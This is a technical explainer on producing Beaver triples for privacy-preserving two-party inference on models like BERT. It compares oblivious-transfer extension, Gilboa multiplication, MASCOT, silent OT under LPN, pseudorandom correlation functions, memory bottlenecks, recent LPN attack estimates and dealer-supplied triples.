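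In the standard form, 1-out-of-2 OT, the sender has two messages and the receiver selects one with a choice bit. The sender does not learn the choice bit, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message.

Protocols for making triples mostly use two variants of OT that send less data. In random OT, the sender has no input. The protocol gives it two random messages and gives the receiver one of them. *Secure and Efficient L^p-Norm Computation for Two-Party Learning Applications* (Arastehfard, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes correlated OT, in which the sender supplies a rule for turning one message into the other, such as "add 5". The protocol draws the first message at random and applies the rule to get the second.

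A single OT is slow because it needs public-key cryptography. Two parties who can run OT can also use it to agree on a secret key over a public channel, which ciphers and hash functions alone are not known to allow. BERT's softmax uses nearly 300 million bit triples per request, and each bit triple takes two OTs. Even at 10,000 public-key OTs per second, one request would take more than 16 hours.

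### From 128 transfers to millions

Ishai, Kilian and colleagues solved this problem in *Extending Oblivious Transfers Efficiently* (2003). Their method, OT extension, turns a small number of public-key OTs, called base OTs, into millions of OTs that each take little computation. They compare it to encrypting a long message, where a public key protects only a short key and a fast cipher encrypts the message itself. Beaver had already shown that extension was possible, but with a method that needed cryptographic work for every gate in a circuit that generates pseudorandom bits, which made it impractical.

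Suppose the parties want *m* OTs, and the receiver has a choice bit for each. The base OTs run with the roles swapped:

1. The sender draws a secret string *s* of 128 random bits. The receiver draws a random table of bits, *T*, with *m* rows and 128 columns.
2. The parties run 128 base OTs, one per column. In each, the receiver offers the column of *T* as it is, and the same column XORed with the list of *m* choice bits. The sender picks between them with one bit of *s*.
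3. The sender now has a table *Q*. If the receiver's choice bit for row *j* is 0, row *j* of *Q* equals row *j* of *T*. If it is 1, row *j* of *Q* equals row *j* of *T* XOR *s*.
4. For the *j*-th OT, the sender hashes row *j* of *Q* to mask its first message and hashes the same row XOR *s* to mask its second. It sends both masked messages.
5. The receiver hashes row *j* of *T*, which removes the mask from the message it chose.

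With four columns, *s* might be 1011 and the receiver's row might be 0110. If the choice bit is 1, the sender's row is 0110 XOR 1011 = 1101. The sender masks the first message with the hash of 1101 and the second with the hash of 1101 XOR 1011 = 0110. The receiver knows 0110, so it can open the second message. To open the first, it would have to guess *s*, which has 2^128 possible values when there are 128 columns. The sender sees only one version of each column, and either version alone is uniformly random, so it learns nothing about the choice bits.

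Every row uses the same *s*, so the hash function's outputs must look unrelated even though their hidden inputs all differ by one fixed string. Ishai and colleagues call this property correlation robustness.

Each column has one bit per OT, but the base OTs only need to transfer short random seeds. The receiver inputs a pair of seeds to each base OT, and both sides expand the seeds they hold to the length of a column. With 128 columns, sending both versions of every column, masked with the expanded seeds, would take 256 bits per OT. Asharov, Lindell and colleagues (2013) reduced this to 128 bits in *More Efficient Oblivious Transfer and Extensions for Faster Secure Computation*. In their protocol, the receiver uses the expansion of the first seed as the column of *T*, so it only has to send a correction for the other version.

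The sender's messages add further communication. According to Zohner's (2013) slides for *More Efficient Oblivious Transfer*, correlated OT halves the sender's communication because the hash output serves as the first message. In random OT, hash outputs serve as both messages, so the sender transmits nothing.

Later methods reduced the 128 bits as well. *Improved OT Extension for Transferring Short Secrets* (Kolesnikov and Kumaresan, 2013) made OT extension two to three times more efficient for short messages. SoftSpokenOT (Lawrence Roy, 2022) sends 128/*k* bits per OT for a small number *k*, but needs about 2^(*k*−1)/*k* times the computation. With *k* = 4, it sends 32 bits per OT and does about twice the computation. Silent generation removes almost all of this communication but relies on a newer assumption.

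The older assumptions behind OT extension are a reason for a cautious provider to choose it. *MiniMPC* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2026) outlines a planned submission to the US standards agency NIST that builds a whole protocol suite on SoftSpokenOT and AES. It leaves out the base OTs so that users can pick either a classical method or one meant to withstand quantum computers. After the base OTs, every step uses symmetric cryptography.

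### Bit triples from two transfers

*Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) describes the standard way to make a bit triple. Each server draws its own random shares of *a* and *b*. As with HE, the hard part is computing the two cross terms, and each takes one OT.

Suppose server 0 holds *a*₀ = 1 and *b*₀ = 0, and server 1 holds *a*₁ = 0 and *b*₁ = 1. Server 0 draws a random bit *r*₀ = 1 and, as the sender, offers the messages *r*₀ and *r*₀ XOR *a*₀, which are 1 and 0. Server 1 uses *b*₁ = 1 as its choice bit and receives the second message, 0. For any values of these bits, server 1 receives *a*₀*b*₁ XOR *r*₀, so the two servers hold shares of the cross term *a*₀*b*₁.

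The servers then swap roles. Server 1 draws *r*₁ = 1 and offers *r*₁ and *r*₁ XOR *a*₁, which are both 1. Server 0 uses *b*₀ = 0 to choose the first and receives 1. Each server then XORs its local product, its own random bit and the bit it received. Server 0 computes 0 XOR 1 XOR 1 = 0, and server 1 computes 0 XOR 1 XOR 0 = 1. The shares combine to 1, which is correct because *a* and *b* are both 1.

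Random OT reduces the communication further. The protocol gives server 0 two random bits, and server 0 uses the first as *r*₀ and the XOR of the two as *a*₀. The receiver's random choice bit becomes *b*₁. Neither server has to send a correction, because *a* and *b* only need to be random.

A bit triple takes two random OTs, or 256 bits of traffic with the basic extension. BERT's softmax would need about 9.5 gigabytes per request, which takes 76 seconds to send at one gigabit per second. SoftSpokenOT with *k* = 4 would reduce this to 2.4 gigabytes. The traffic is large, but the computation is fast. In 2013, Asharov and colleagues evaluated a circuit with 1.29 billion AND gates at 1.2 million gates per second.

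### Multiplying numbers one bit at a time

The same idea works for whole numbers. Gilboa's *Two Party RSA Key Generation* (1999) uses it to let two parties create an RSA key without either learning its secret prime factors. Each prime is the sum of two secret numbers, one from each party, so multiplying the primes produces two cross terms, as in a triple.

Gilboa's method multiplies one party's number *a* by the other's number *b* using one OT for each bit of *a*. The party with *a* is the receiver, and the bits of *a* are its choices. For bit *i*, the sender offers a random mask and the same mask plus 2^*i*·*b*. The receiver gets a masked, shifted copy of *b* wherever *a* has a 1, as in long multiplication.

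Take *a* = 11, which is 1011 in binary, and *b* = 5, with all arithmetic modulo 16:

| Bit *i* | Bit of 11 | Sender's mask | 2^*i*·5 mod 16 | Messages offered | Receiver gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 or 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 12 or 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 9 or 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 or 12 | 12 |

The receiver adds the numbers it received to get 8 + 6 + 9 + 12 = 35, which is 3 modulo 16. The sender negates the sum of its masks to get −28, which is 4 modulo 16. These shares add up to 7, and 11·5 = 55 is also 7 modulo 16. The masks make each number the receiver sees random, and the sender sees nothing.

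The two messages always differ by an amount the sender knows, so correlated OT is enough. An *l*-bit cross term takes *l* correlated OTs, and a triple takes 2*l*. With 128 bits for the extension and *l* bits for the sender's correction, the traffic per triple is

2*l*·(128 + *l*) bits.

A 32-bit triple takes 64 OTs, which use 1,024 bytes for the extension and 256 for the corrections. A 64-bit triple takes 3,072 bytes in all, about 14 times the 212 bytes that Lu and colleagues measured with HE. The corrections grow with the square of the bit length, and they take more bytes than the extension once numbers are longer than 128 bits. The parties can roughly halve the corrections by leaving out the last *i* bits of 2^*i*·*b*, which are always zero.

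Gilboa also gave an HE version of the protocol and judged it much more efficient in both computation and communication. That judgment was reasonable in 1999, when each of the 2,048 OTs for a 1,024-bit key needed public-key operations. Four years later, OT extension removed most of that computation, but the communication remained.

### Measured speeds

*ORQ* (Baum, Buxbaum and colleagues, 2025), a system for running queries on secret-shared tables, provides the most detailed recent benchmark. It times triple generation separately for its semi-honest two-party mode, using up to 64 threads and batches of up to 16 million triples. The tests ran on a cluster of machines with 96-core AMD EPYC 9655P processors and 256 gigabytes of memory each.

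They compared Gilboa's method with one that Doerner and colleagues published in 2025. That method splits each number into remainders modulo many small primes, multiplies the remainders separately and reassembles the product using the Chinese remainder theorem. The remainders have only a few bits each, so the OTs carry short corrections, and the traffic grows with *l*·log *l* instead of *l*². Baum and colleagues report speeds in bits of output, which convert to these numbers of triples per second:

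| Bit length | Gilboa | Small primes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 million | 1.4 million |
| 16 | 10 million | 1.6 million |
| 32 | 5.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 64 | 2.4 million | 0.75 million |
| 128 | 0.65 million | 0.44 million |

Measured rates for bit triples ranged from 87 to 130 million per second. At 120 million per second, generating the bit triples for BERT's softmax would take about 2.5 seconds.

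Gilboa's method was faster at every length, but the small-prime method used less than half as much traffic at 64 bits and a fifth as much at 128 bits. Baum and colleagues think the small-prime method is practical for wide-area networks, where bandwidth may limit speed more than computation does. They also expect better engineering to make it faster, since theirs appears to be the first published implementation.

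These speeds depend on silent OT generation and a fast network. Silent generation avoids almost all of the 128 bits of traffic per OT, so a bit triple took only about two bits of communication. Baum and colleagues give no network speed for this test, but it must have been high, because 2.4 million 64-bit triples per second need about 20 gigabits per second of corrections, counting both directions. The 128-bit run comes to about 21 gigabits per second, so the link may have limited that run more than the processors did.

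In a matrix product, each entry of the left matrix multiplies a whole row of the right one. The entry's bits stay the same throughout, so one set of OTs can serve the entire row. The parties run each OT once, on a short seed, and expand the seed into as many masks as they need. Gilboa saved OTs the same way when one party kept the same numbers and the other tried new ones.

For the BERT weight product, the 98,304 entries of the left matrix take 6.3 million OTs instead of nearly five billion. But each OT carries corrections for 768 numbers, about 25,000 bits on average. The total is just under 20 gigabytes, close to the 18 gigabytes that Lu and colleagues measured for an OT library. OT extension accounts for only about half a percent of this, so even silent OT would hardly reduce it. HE needs 5 megabytes for the same product.

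If multiplications take many more resources than comparisons, a provider can also change the model. Arastehfard and colleagues replaced the convolutions in an image network with sums of absolute differences, which need comparisons instead of products of secret numbers. This reduced communication by up to a factor of three compared with leading systems, while running time and accuracy stayed about the same. The provider has to train the model for this substitution, so the method is of little use for an existing model.

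### Malicious parties and MASCOT

The basic protocols are safe only if both parties follow them. In OT extension, a malicious receiver can use different choice bits in different columns. If it flips one row's choice bit in a single column, the sender's mask for that row depends on a single bit of *s*. A receiver that can guess the sender's message can learn that bit by testing both values. After 128 such rows it knows all of *s* and can read every message. Ishai and colleagues prevented this with a spot check that multiplied the work by a security factor. Later protocols check random combinations of the rows instead, which adds very little traffic.

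In Gilboa's multiplication, a sender who cheats can learn one of the receiver's secret bits. In the example above, suppose the sender uses 6 instead of 5 in the OT for bit 2. The receiver's bit there is 0, so it picks the plain mask and the product is still correct. If the bit were 1, the product would be wrong by 4. A later check on the triple would expose the error only in that case, so a sender who passes the check learns that the bit is 0.

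MASCOT, published in 2016 by Marcel Keller, Emmanuela Orsini and Peter Scholl, was designed to make triples safely under these conditions. The parties multiply several random values of *a* by the same *b*, then choose random public coefficients and use them to combine the results. A cheater has an even chance of being caught with each guess at a bit, and so can learn only a few bits before the protocol stops. Knowing a few bits spread over several values reveals almost nothing about their random combination.

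MASCOT also needs the SPDZ tags, which the parties compute with the same OT-based multiplication. Because the secret key in the tags stays fixed for the whole session, the parties can run the base OTs once, with the bits of the key as choices, and expand the seeds again for each new value. The protocol ends with the usual check, which sacrifices a second triple. Keller, Orsini and Scholl report an overhead of less than six times that of semi-honest security. Much of it is communication, which was already too high with OT.

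Tags for single bits take almost no extra work, because OT extension produces them as a by-product. After step 3, the receiver holds a choice bit and a row of *T*, and the sender holds *s* and a row of *Q*. The receiver's row can serve as the tag on its bit. To claim the opposite bit, the receiver would have to present its row XOR *s*, but it doesn't know *s*. Cui and colleagues plan to build tagged bit triples from correlated OT in this way, for any number of parties, even if all but one are malicious. They have not yet published speeds.

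### Which networks favour OT

For matrix products, HE is faster than oblivious transfer on any network a service is likely to have. At 100 gigabits per second, the 20 gigabytes of corrections for the BERT product would still take about 1.6 seconds to send. Lu and colleagues finished the same product with HE in about half a second at 400 megabits per second.

OT has a clear advantage for bit triples, but the basic extension still sends gigabytes per request, so a provider on a slow link would want SoftSpokenOT or silent generation.

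For ordinary 64-bit triples, which activation functions use, the faster method depends on bandwidth. At one gigabit per second, Lu and colleagues' HE method would make a million triples in about 3.3 seconds, roughly half of it spent computing. Gilboa's method with basic OT extension would send about 2.6 gigabytes even with the shortened corrections, which would take at least 10 seconds even if the link were full in both directions the whole time. At ten gigabits per second, the two methods are about even, because the OT transfer would take one to two seconds and HE would still need its computing time. Above that, OT is faster. Silent generation lowers the break-even point to roughly one or two gigabits per second. These are rough estimates because the measurements come from different machines and thread counts.

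De Viti and colleagues tested whole protocols at bandwidths from 1 to 20 gigabits per second and found that a slower link can change which one is fastest. Bandwidth can limit protocols secure against a malicious majority unless most of their work is arithmetic. These results support the general pattern but don't give a precise break-even point for making triples.

The choice between OT and HE also depends on who the parties are. Exchanging gigabytes is easy for two servers in well-connected data centres but hard for a client on a home connection. With OT, the client also does about as much computing as the provider and sends a large share of the traffic, whereas with HE it only encrypts and decrypts. A service whose clients compute directly with it therefore has good reason to use HE for the weight products and OT for the comparisons, as Lu and colleagues do.

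## Expanding short seeds into triples

Basic OT extension mostly sends random-looking data, which two parties can instead compute from short seeds. In silent generation, the parties exchange a few messages to set up one seed each, then expand their seeds into millions of OTs or triples without further communication. Cryptographers call the tool for this a pseudorandom correlation generator.

In *Efficient Pseudorandom Correlation Generators* (2019), Boyle, Couteau and colleagues built the first practical generator for OT. They estimated that two 10-kilobyte seeds expand into a million random OTs, which fill 16 megabytes on the receiver's machine and 32 on the sender's. Counting the setup, each OT takes up to 3 bits of traffic, compared with 128 for the basic extension. Baum and colleagues measured two bits of traffic per bit triple with silent OT. At that rate, BERT's softmax needs about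 75 megabytes per request instead of 9.5 gigabytes. Sending 75 megabytes takes 0.6 seconds at one gigabit per second.

Silent generation also lets a provider keep one short seed for each potential client and expand it when a session looks likely, so the provider stores the bulky output only briefly. Malicious parties have fewer chances to cheat because nobody sends anything during the expansion. Someone watching the network also learns less, because a small setup doesn't reveal that a large joint computation is coming.

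In return, the parties do more computing and rely on a newer assumption, learning parity with noise (LPN).

### A tree with one missing leaf

Silent OT produces the same relation as OT extension. The sender holds one secret 128-bit offset Δ for all the OTs. For each OT, the sender also holds a random string *v*, and the receiver holds a choice bit *u* and the string *w* = *v* XOR *u*·Δ.

Later in 2019, Boyle, Couteau and colleagues, in *Efficient Two-Round OT Extension and Silent Non-Interactive Secure Computation*, simplified the way to set this up. The parties build a tree of pseudorandom values:

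1. The sender puts a random seed at the root. A generator, usually two AES calls, turns each node into two children. After twelve levels, the tree has 4,096 leaves.
2. The receiver secretly picks one leaf. At each level, the sender XORs all the left children together, does the same with the right children, and offers the two sums in an OT. The receiver takes the sum for the side that the path to its leaf avoids.
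3. Working down from the top, the receiver uses these sums to compute every leaf except the one it picked.
4. The sender sends the XOR of all the leaves and Δ. The receiver cancels the leaves it knows, which leaves the missing one XOR Δ.

Suppose a tree has four leaves, the receiver picks leaf 1, and Δ is 1011. The path to leaf 1 goes left first, so the receiver takes the right node and expands it into leaves 2 and 3. Leaf 1 is itself a right child, so at the next level the receiver takes the sum of the left children, leaves 0 and 2. It already knows leaf 2, so it can work out leaf 0. The receiver then uses the sender's last message, 1000, to get 0001.

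| Leaf | Sender's string | Receiver's string | Choice bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0110 | 0110 | 0 |
| 1 | 1010 | 0001 | 1 |
| 2 | 0011 | 0011 | 0 |
| 3 | 1100 | 1100 | 0 |

The XOR of the two strings is zero in every row except the one for leaf 1, where it is Δ. The sender doesn't know which row that is, and the receiver can't extract Δ because the missing leaf masks it.

A tree with 4,096 leaves takes 12 OTs, one per level. They can run in parallel because the receiver chooses its leaf beforehand, so the setup takes two rounds. In the earlier design, neither party knew the leaf's position, and the number of rounds grew with the depth of the tree.

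### Why the receiver needs errors

These OTs are useless on their own because nearly all the choice bits are zero. One configuration in *Ironman* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a hardware design for silent OT, uses 480 trees covering about 1.2 million positions, and the choice bit is 1 at only 480 of them.

To make the bits look random, the parties mix in 168,000 finished OTs from an earlier batch. A public table assigns ten of these to every new position. Each party XORs its own ten strings with the string from its tree. If *w* = *v* XOR *u*·Δ holds for several OTs, it also holds for their XOR. Each of the receiver's new choice bits is therefore the XOR of ten old ones, flipped at the 480 positions that only the receiver knows.

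Without the flips, every new choice bit would be a known combination of 168,000 unknown bits, and an attacker who learned about that many choice bits could solve the equations and predict the rest. The flips introduce errors, so the attacker has to find 168,000 equations that contain none. A random selection succeeds about once in 2^102 tries, and each try requires solving a system of that size. Lin and colleagues estimate that breaking this configuration takes about 2^140 operations. LPN is the assumption that no attack does much better.

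Finally, the parties hash each string, as in OT extension, to remove the common offset. They use about 173,000 of the outputs to produce the next batch, so the public-key OTs run only once, and 2^20 usable OTs remain.

Boyle and colleagues' own implementation compresses a longer sparse vector with a public matrix, so it doesn't need a stock of earlier OTs. Its security relies on dual LPN, an equivalent form of the LPN assumption. The program sent 1,000 to 2,000 times less data than earlier OT extension protocols but needed about ten times as much computation. It was about 5 times as fast as those protocols at 100 megabits per second and 47 times as fast at 10 megabits per second.

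A malicious sender can try to guess a bit of the receiver's position by putting an error into one of the two sums at some level. Boyle and colleagues added a check that exposes wrong guesses, but a sender who guesses right goes undetected. The scheme's security therefore depends on LPN staying hard even after a little leakage. A similar construction produces large batches of the tags that SPDZ protocols use, with almost no traffic.

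The seeds are shorter than the triples they expand into, so the triples can't be truly random. Boyle and colleagues constructed a protocol that is secure with ideal correlated randomness but insecure when a particular generator supplies it. They also proved that a generator can safely replace ideal correlated randomness in any protocol that stays secure when a cheating party chooses its own share of the randomness. Ordinary triple protocols meet that condition.

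### Triples of whole numbers

In silent OT, every product has the same factor, Δ. An arithmetic triple contains the product of two fresh random numbers, so the parties need a way to multiply two pseudorandom vectors. With ordinary LPN, expanding *n* triples takes more than *n*² steps, or over a trillion for a million triples.

Boyle and colleagues found a faster way in 2020 by replacing the vectors with polynomials. It works roughly like this:

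1. Server 0 draws two sparse polynomials, *e* and *e*′, which have many coefficients but only a few that aren't zero. Server 1 draws *f* and *f*′ in the same way.
2. With a public random polynomial *h*, server 0 computes *a* = *h*·*e* + *e*′ and server 1 computes *b* = *h*·*f* + *f*′. Both look random under ring-LPN, a version of LPN for polynomials.
3. The product *ab* equals *h*²·*ef* + *h*·(*ef*′ + *e*′*f*) + *e*′*f*′. The servers obtain shares of the four sparse products and do the rest locally, because *h* is public.
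4. A number-theoretic transform turns the one polynomial product into as many separate products as there are slots, as in HE.

The third step takes most of the work. Suppose *e* contains the term 5*X*² and *f* contains 3*X*⁴. Their product is 15*X*⁶, but server 0 knows only the exponent 2 and server 1 only the exponent 4, and neither may learn that the product is at position 6. The tree from silent OT doesn't work here because its receiver has to know the position.

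The servers use a distributed point function instead. This is the simplest kind of function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys that the parties evaluate separately. Each key expands into a full-length vector of shares, and the two vectors add up to zero everywhere except at one position that neither server knows. The setup is more complicated, and the servers need many more trees, because the product of two polynomials with *t* nonzero terms each can have up to *t*² nonzero terms.

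Rieder (2024), in *Generation of Authenticated Secret-Shared Scaled Unit Vectors for Beaver Triples*, counted the work needed to generate a batch of 2^20 authenticated triples over 128-bit numbers, which takes up about 100 megabytes. Conventional protocols that resist malicious parties send a few gigabytes to generate the batch, while the ring-LPN method sends about 1.5 megabytes, or 12 bits per triple. However, the ring-LPN method needs 3.4 billion AES calls, more than 3,000 per triple, and about as many multiplications, even after Rieder reduced the computation by 20%. Rieder expected the batch to supply an online phase for only a few seconds.

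*Silentium* (Rieder, 2025) then implemented the whole generator. It reports that the method reduced traffic by three orders of magnitude compared with "previous offline phases", and that the program ran faster than the offline phases in MP-SPDZ, a widely used library. *Silentium revisited* (Rieder and Sorbera, 2026) reports a saving of one order of magnitude compared with MP-SPDZ's protocols, and similar running times.

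The two savings have different baselines, but the setup's own inputs probably also explain part of the gap. By Rieder's 2024 count, the setup uses about 4 megabytes of other correlated randomness. Generating that conventionally would take roughly 100 megabytes of traffic, which reduces the saving from a thousandfold or more to a few tens of times. Rieder and Sorbera address this by expanding a small batch of triples into a large one, which can then supply the setup. They also corrected an error in the original protocol description.

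Silentium's triples also don't match the arithmetic of most private-inference systems, which compute modulo 2^64. The 2025 version makes triples modulo a prime, and the 2026 version adds binary fields. A provider would have to change its arithmetic or find a triple generator that works modulo a power of two.

Silent generation of ordinary triples doesn't help with weight products either, because the servers would still have to open separate masks for every scalar multiplication.

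### Triples on demand

A generator expands its seed all at once, and the parties have to store the result. With a pseudorandom correlation function, the parties can do one setup and then compute any one of billions of triples when they need it, without storing the others or exchanging messages.

In *Pseudorandom Correlation Functions from Ring-LWR*, Hasler, Reisert and Küsters (2025) build a pseudorandom correlation function from fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which can run computations of any length on encrypted numbers. In the setup, the parties jointly create an encryption key, and each receives a share of the decryption key. Later, both treat the same public random data as two ciphertexts, which would decrypt to pseudorandom numbers *a* and *b*. Each party removes excess noise from the ciphertexts and multiplies them to get an encryption of *ab*. It then decrypts all three ciphertexts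 with its key share to get additive shares of *a*, *b* and *ab*.

This method's security reduces to ring-LWE, a lattice problem of the kind that protects HE ciphertexts, rather than to LPN. It handles large numbers, has a variant for powers of two, and can make matrix triples directly. It is 55 to 116 times as fast as the same approach with AES as the source of randomness, but it is still slow.

In *Pseudorandom Correlation Functions for Multiparty Beaver Triples from Sparse LPN*, Hasler and Reisert use a different method for bit triples. Each server stretches a short secret with a public matrix that has only a few nonzero entries per row, then adds sparse errors. The product of the two servers' results splits into terms that depend on products of the short secrets and terms that involve the errors. The servers handle the error terms with point functions. They generate the products of the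 short secrets by repeating the procedure with even shorter secrets, which keeps their keys small compared with the output.

The keys take up 1.68 gigabytes for about a billion triples. Hasler and Reisert calculated from the number of AES calls that the speed is 3.2 to 28 times that of the previous best function, from 2022, which needs 15-gigabyte keys.

*Pseudorandom Correlation Generators for Multiparty Beaver Triples over F2* (Miao, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) focuses on more than two servers. Silent OT works between pairs of servers, but a bit triple for three servers requires each server to use the same share of *a* with both of the others. FOLEAGE, a protocol from 2024, solves this with one bit of traffic per server for each triple. The 2025 paper's generator lets a server choose its share once and reuse it in every pairing. For 2^36 triples, it sends 2.4 times less data than FOLEAGE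 with three servers and 1.2 times less with five. The saving shrinks as servers are added because the setup runs once for every ordered pair of servers.

The setup for about a billion products took 3.5 minutes and 255 megabytes on a local network. The expansion needs about 229,000 bit operations per triple. The table shows how long each method would take to supply the triples for BERT's softmax.

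| Method | Bit triples per second | Time for 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Silent OT, two servers (Baum and colleagues) | about 120 million | 2.5 seconds |
| Miao and colleagues | 31,000 | 2.7 hours |
| Hasler and Reisert | 293 to 2,551 | 33 hours to 12 days |
| Correlation function from 2022 | 91 | 38 days |
| Hasler and colleagues | 9 | about a year |

The hardware and thread counts differ, and the last row is for a method designed for large numbers but tested on single bits. Even so, the gaps are so large that a two-party service has little reason to use anything but silent OT for its comparisons.

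### Memory becomes the bottleneck

With silent OT, the 9.5 gigabytes pass through each machine's memory instead of the network. Every OT starts as a 128-bit string, even if a bit triple keeps only one or two of those bits. For each string, the processor also fetches ten entries from random places in a table of several megabytes and does a single XOR with each. For BERT's softmax, these small, scattered reads total about 96 gigabytes.

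Lin and colleagues profiled the two steps on a 24-core Xeon server. The speed of AES limited the tree step, while memory bandwidth limited the mixing step. In systems where GPUs and better protocols had already sped up the matrix products, silent OT took 51% to 69% of the total inference time. Running it on a GPU as well made it 5.9 times as fast.

The Ironman design puts small processors on the memory modules, close to the data. It replaces AES with ChaCha8, a cipher that produces four blocks per call, and gives each tree node four children instead of two. Together, these changes make the tree step six times as fast. Ironman also reorders the memory reads so that more of them hit the cache. The reads need reordering only once because the public table never changes.

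Lin and colleagues tested this hardware in simulation. They report OT speed-ups over the Xeon of up to 39 times with the smaller cache and up to 237 times with the larger one. The weakest results were 3.7 and 5 times.

Inference as a whole sped up less. On a 3-gigabit-per-second network with very little delay, the time for BERT-base fell from 528 seconds to 190, and the speed-up across all models was about 2 to 3.4 times. Silent OT had taken 51% to 69% of the time, so eliminating it altogether would have given about the same speed-up. At 400 megabits per second and a 20-millisecond delay, the speed-up was only 1.3 to 1.8 times, because sending the remaining messages took most of the time.

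Memory is a bigger problem for small clients. *Interflow* (Totonchi Asl, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Cheetah ran ResNet-50 with four threads, the silent OT generators took up 1.4 gigabytes, or 56% of the client's peak memory. Each thread needs two generators, one for each role, and each generator has its own table and buffer.

Totonchi Asl and colleagues point out that the receiver can store just the few values it got for each tree and rebuild the leaves shortly before it needs them. The sender can't delay this step because its setup messages depend on the expanded tree. Their hardware design delays the receiver's expansion and reduces memory use by up to 37%.

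Parties can also store finished triples instead of OTs. *SecONNds* converts silent OTs into bit triples in the offline phase and keeps them in a buffer, which a generator refills in chunks sized for silent OT. A bit triple takes three bits per party, while the two OTs used to make it take at least 32 bytes. When the buffer is full, the parties only have to open masked bits in the online phase. Max pooling, which picks the largest value in a window, ran 17 times as fast as in earlier systems, ReLU 11 times and truncation 2.1 times. SqueezeNet, a small image model, took 3.6 seconds on a CPU with 420 megabytes of total traffic.

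Silent generation does not reduce the online traffic from masked bits. Each AND still takes four bits, so BERT's softmax would take about 150 megabytes online, twice as much as the silent preparation.

### The record of LPN

The methods above rely on different versions of LPN, and the evidence for their security varies. Two earlier correlation functions introduced their own versions. The 2022 function with 15-gigabyte keys uses expand-accumulate LPN, and its keys are that large because a 2023 attack showed that more aggressive parameters were insecure. The other version is variable-density LPN. Researchers found a flaw in the argument that it resists a common class of attacks, and the repair covers only single bits. Hasler and colleagues note that nobody has reduced ring-LPN to a standard lattice problem. Hasler and Reisert chose sparse LPN because it is better established.

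Silent OT mostly uses LPN with regular noise, where the positions are divided into equal blocks with exactly one error in each. This suits the trees, since each one covers a block, but it also helps attackers. Two positions in the same block can't both hold an error, so the product of their error values is always zero, which gives the attacker an extra equation for every such pair.

In the best attacks, the attacker guesses that certain positions are free of errors, uses the linear equations to eliminate more unknowns, and then solves the remaining system. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Regular Syndrome Decoding Is Easier Than Previously Estimated*, found that the guesses are much more likely to all be right if they are spread evenly over the blocks. In blocks of four positions, two guesses in the same block are both right half the time, while one guess in each of two blocks gives 9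 chances in 16. An attack needs thousands of guesses, so these small differences multiply. On one benchmark, an even spread raised the chance that every guess is right from 2^−62 to 2^−40. This and some smaller improvements reduced the estimated work from 2^114 operations to less than 2^85.

Kim and colleagues then reassessed parameters that designers had chosen for 128-bit security, meaning that an attack should take about 2^128 operations:

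| Parameters | Estimated security in bits |
|---|---|
| Ferret, a silent OT protocol from 2020, smaller set | 98 |
| Ferret, larger set | 110 |
| Parameters revised in 2024 to restore 128 bits | 80 to 111 |
| Generators that reuse error positions across batches (2025) | 77 to 105 |
| Miao and colleagues | 64 to 87 |

These estimates rest on two heuristic assumptions, which Kim and colleagues tested by experiment for single bits. An attack on Ferret would take 2^98 operations, which is still far out of reach. A well-funded organisation could probably carry out the 2^64 operations needed to attack the weakest of Miao and colleagues' parameter sets, so nobody should use those parameters as published. Lin and colleagues rated their parameters at 130 to 142 bits of security, but Kim and colleagues didn't test them, so they need a new check.

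The usual response is to raise the parameters, but adding errors doesn't always make an attack much harder. In Kim and colleagues' benchmarks for single bits, 76% more errors among 4,096 positions raised the work needed for an attack from 2^75 to 2^104. Among a million positions, 74% more errors raised it only from 2^78 to 2^80. Large batches, where silent OT is most efficient, will therefore probably need a longer secret. That requires a bigger table for the mixing step, and the table already strains the processor's cache.

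Security estimates for Ferret's smaller parameter set have fallen from 138 bits with a 2024 method to 127 in 2025 and 98 in 2026. This matters even if nobody can carry out the attack today, because a server can keep the protocol messages and try again when better attacks appear. For a hospital whose records must stay private for decades, SoftSpokenOT may be the safer choice even though it sends more data, because it doesn't depend on LPN.

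## Letting a third party supply the triples

A hospital that wants to avoid both LPN and gigabytes of OT traffic can let an outside party, called a dealer or trusted third party, make the triples. The computing parties must not learn *a* or *b*, but the dealer may know both, provided it sees nothing else. It draws *a* and *b*, multiplies them as ordinary numbers, splits *a*, *b* and their product into shares, and sends each computing party its own.

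Generating the triples takes the dealer very little computation. For a 128-token request, the products with BERT-base's weights need about 11 billion multiplications, which a server processor finishes in a second or so. A comparable job under HE took 58 seconds on Lu and colleagues' 64-core machine. The dealer finishes before the request arrives and takes no part in the inference. It never receives an input, a weight or a message from the online phase, so it learns nothing about the client or the model unless it colludes with one of the parties.

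The idea goes back to Beaver's *Commodity-Based Cryptography* (1997), in which independent servers sell correlated randomness to customers, who may buy from several servers in case some are corrupt. Most later systems simplified this to a single dealer that everyone trusts.

### One correction per triple

Without any compression, the dealer sends six numbers per triple, three to each server. Short seeds reduce that to one:

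1. The dealer agrees on a secret seed with each server.
2. Server 0 expands its seed into shares of *a*, *b* and *c*. Server 1 expands its own seed into shares of *a* and *b* only.
3. The dealer has both seeds, so it computes the same shares, adds them up to get *a* and *b*, and multiplies.
4. The dealer subtracts server 0's share of *c* from the product and sends the result to server 1, which uses it as its share of *c*.

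In the example modulo 256, server 0's seed yields 77, 240 and 180, and server 1's yields 23 and 216. The dealer adds the shares to get *a* = 100 and *b* = 200, whose product is 32. It then sends server 1 32 − 180, which is 108. Nothing else has to be sent, and the shares are the same as before.

Using a seed saves more communication with matrix triples, because the product *C* is usually much smaller than *B*. A BERT request needs 106 million triple entries, of which only 10.6 million belong to *C*. The dealer sends 85 megabytes to one server instead of 850 megabytes to each. The other server keeps a 16-byte seed and expands it when needed.

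| Source | Traffic for the 128×768 by 768×768 product | Traffic for the bit triples in BERT's softmax |
|---|---|---|
| HE, one party knowing the weights | 5 MB | not suitable |
| Basic OT extension | about 20 GB | 9.5 GB |
| Silent OT | about 20 GB | 75 MB |
| Dealer with seeds | 0.8 MB | 38 MB |

For the softmax, using the dealer only halves the traffic compared with silent OT, but it saves far more computation because the dealer needs just five pseudorandom bits per triple. For 300 million triples, that is under 200 megabytes of AES output, which one processor core produces in a fraction of a second.

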